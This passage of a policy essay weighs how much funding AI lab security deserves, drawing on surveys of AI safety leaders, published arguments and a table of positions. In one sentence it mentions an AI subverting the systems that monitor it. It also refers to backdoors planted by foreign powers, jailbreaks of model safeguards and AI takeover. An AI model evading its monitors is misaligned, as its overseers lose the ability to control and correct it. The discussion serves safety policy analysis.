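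These ranks are very uncertain. Only four people rated weight security, and if one of them had rated its tractability a point higher, it would have risen from 31st to 22nd. Different people rated different areas, so the survey doesn't show that anyone compared weight security with debate and preferred one to the other. The threshold for severe harm is also far below the catastrophes that concern most people in this dispute.

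The result is more useful to a small funder than to a government, because a programme that achieves little with $10 million can still be a good use of $1 billion. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes for AI infrastructure security over two to five years, while small funders concentrate on tests of dangerous abilities, tools for overseeing AI and testbeds for groups of AI agents.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked people invited to a summit on existential risk in February 2026 which fields most needed significantly more resources. The 58 respondents could each choose up to three of 14 fields. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations were chosen most often. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. One respondent commented that information security, biosecurity and nuclear security seemed to be the ways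 to avoid a takeover.

The same survey is good evidence that timelines affect priorities. People who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. That concern can count for or against lab security, which keeps a powerful model from foreign dictators but also helps whoever controls the model to deny it to everyone else.

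Some readers objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them essays promoting some of the winning causes. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Either way, the survey covers one part of the AI safety community, and others, such as campaigners for a pause, might answer differently.

### Whether people's rankings follow from their beliefs

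Several well-known arguments rank security highly because other work would fail without it. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that trillions of dollars of investment won't matter if China can steal the weights or key algorithmic secrets. The talk *The AI Security Landscape* applies the same reasoning to safety, saying "you can't be safe if you're not secure." According to 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, most of the worst outcomes from AI follow from security failures. Its definition of security covers much more than preventing theft, since its examples include terrorists getting past a model's safeguards and an AI subverting the systems that monitor it.

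These arguments support a large value for the bracket in the formula, but that alone doesn't show that security should get the next dollar. If a theft would do five times as much harm as in the starting case, but the programme removed only 2% of the chance of theft, V would be 0.02.

Other arguments are directly about the value of additional spending. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. First, they bear only part of the harm from theft or sabotage. If a foreign power planted a backdoor to use in a war, for example, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security risks falling behind competitors that don't. Companies' underspending gives governments a good reason to pay for the work that companies won't do themselves.

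*The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* estimates that about 120 people have worked on significantly advancing the field with existential risk in mind, or perhaps 40 to 60 full-time equivalents. If that is right, there is probably useful work left for new people. But progress can also be very hard in a small field, so an example of what the last few recruits achieved would be stronger evidence than the number of people.

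On the other side, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that security makes winning a race more valuable, without claiming that it does more harm than good. *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* goes further by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would have a commercial or military reason to invest much in training one. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach artificial general intelligence could dominate everyone else. The real world is not close to the first extreme, since companies keep building models they probably couldn't protect from a determined state.

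The table also includes positions from earlier sections.

| Who | Rank given to security | Does it follow from their beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Top priority | Partly: a theft could waste other work, but that doesn't show where the next dollar helps most |
| *The AI Security Landscape* | Necessary for safety | Partly, for the same reason |
| Karnofsky | One of four main lines of work | Yes for skilled people, who are scarce; less clearly for money |
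| 80,000 Hours | High | Yes, if security includes controlling AI and preventing misuse |
| Nevo | High for public money | Yes, if that money changes what labs do |
| *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* | Higher than now | Only if new people can make progress |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Urgent, with government help | Yes if timelines are uncertain; a five-year project is too late if they are very short |
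| *What AI companies should do* | Prepare now, switch on later | Yes, if labs will accept the burden when the time comes |
| Brundage | High for weights, low for most insights | Yes |
| Banerjee | High for unreleased models that speed up research, lower for others | Yes |
| *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* | Protect weights, but publish much more | Yes |
| "Security doomers" | Low | Only if weaker thieves don't matter |
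| Supporters of deterrence by sabotage | High against terrorists, low against superpowers | Yes, if the deterrence lasts |
| Jordan | Possibly harmful | Not without evidence that better security would speed up today's race |

The beliefs most clearly support rankings that concern a particular asset or attacker. Brundage, for instance, can separate weights from insights because he thinks one is harder to protect than the other. A ranking of security as a whole is harder to support because the same programme may stop criminals from stealing the weights but do nothing about leaks of know-how.

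People who agree that the main goal is to keep American labs ahead of China may still have reason to favour different measures. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and by distilling American models. Securing model weights would not stop either practice. Someone who accepts this explanation should prioritise closing the loopholes and monitoring customers for distillation, and focus weight security on unreleased models.
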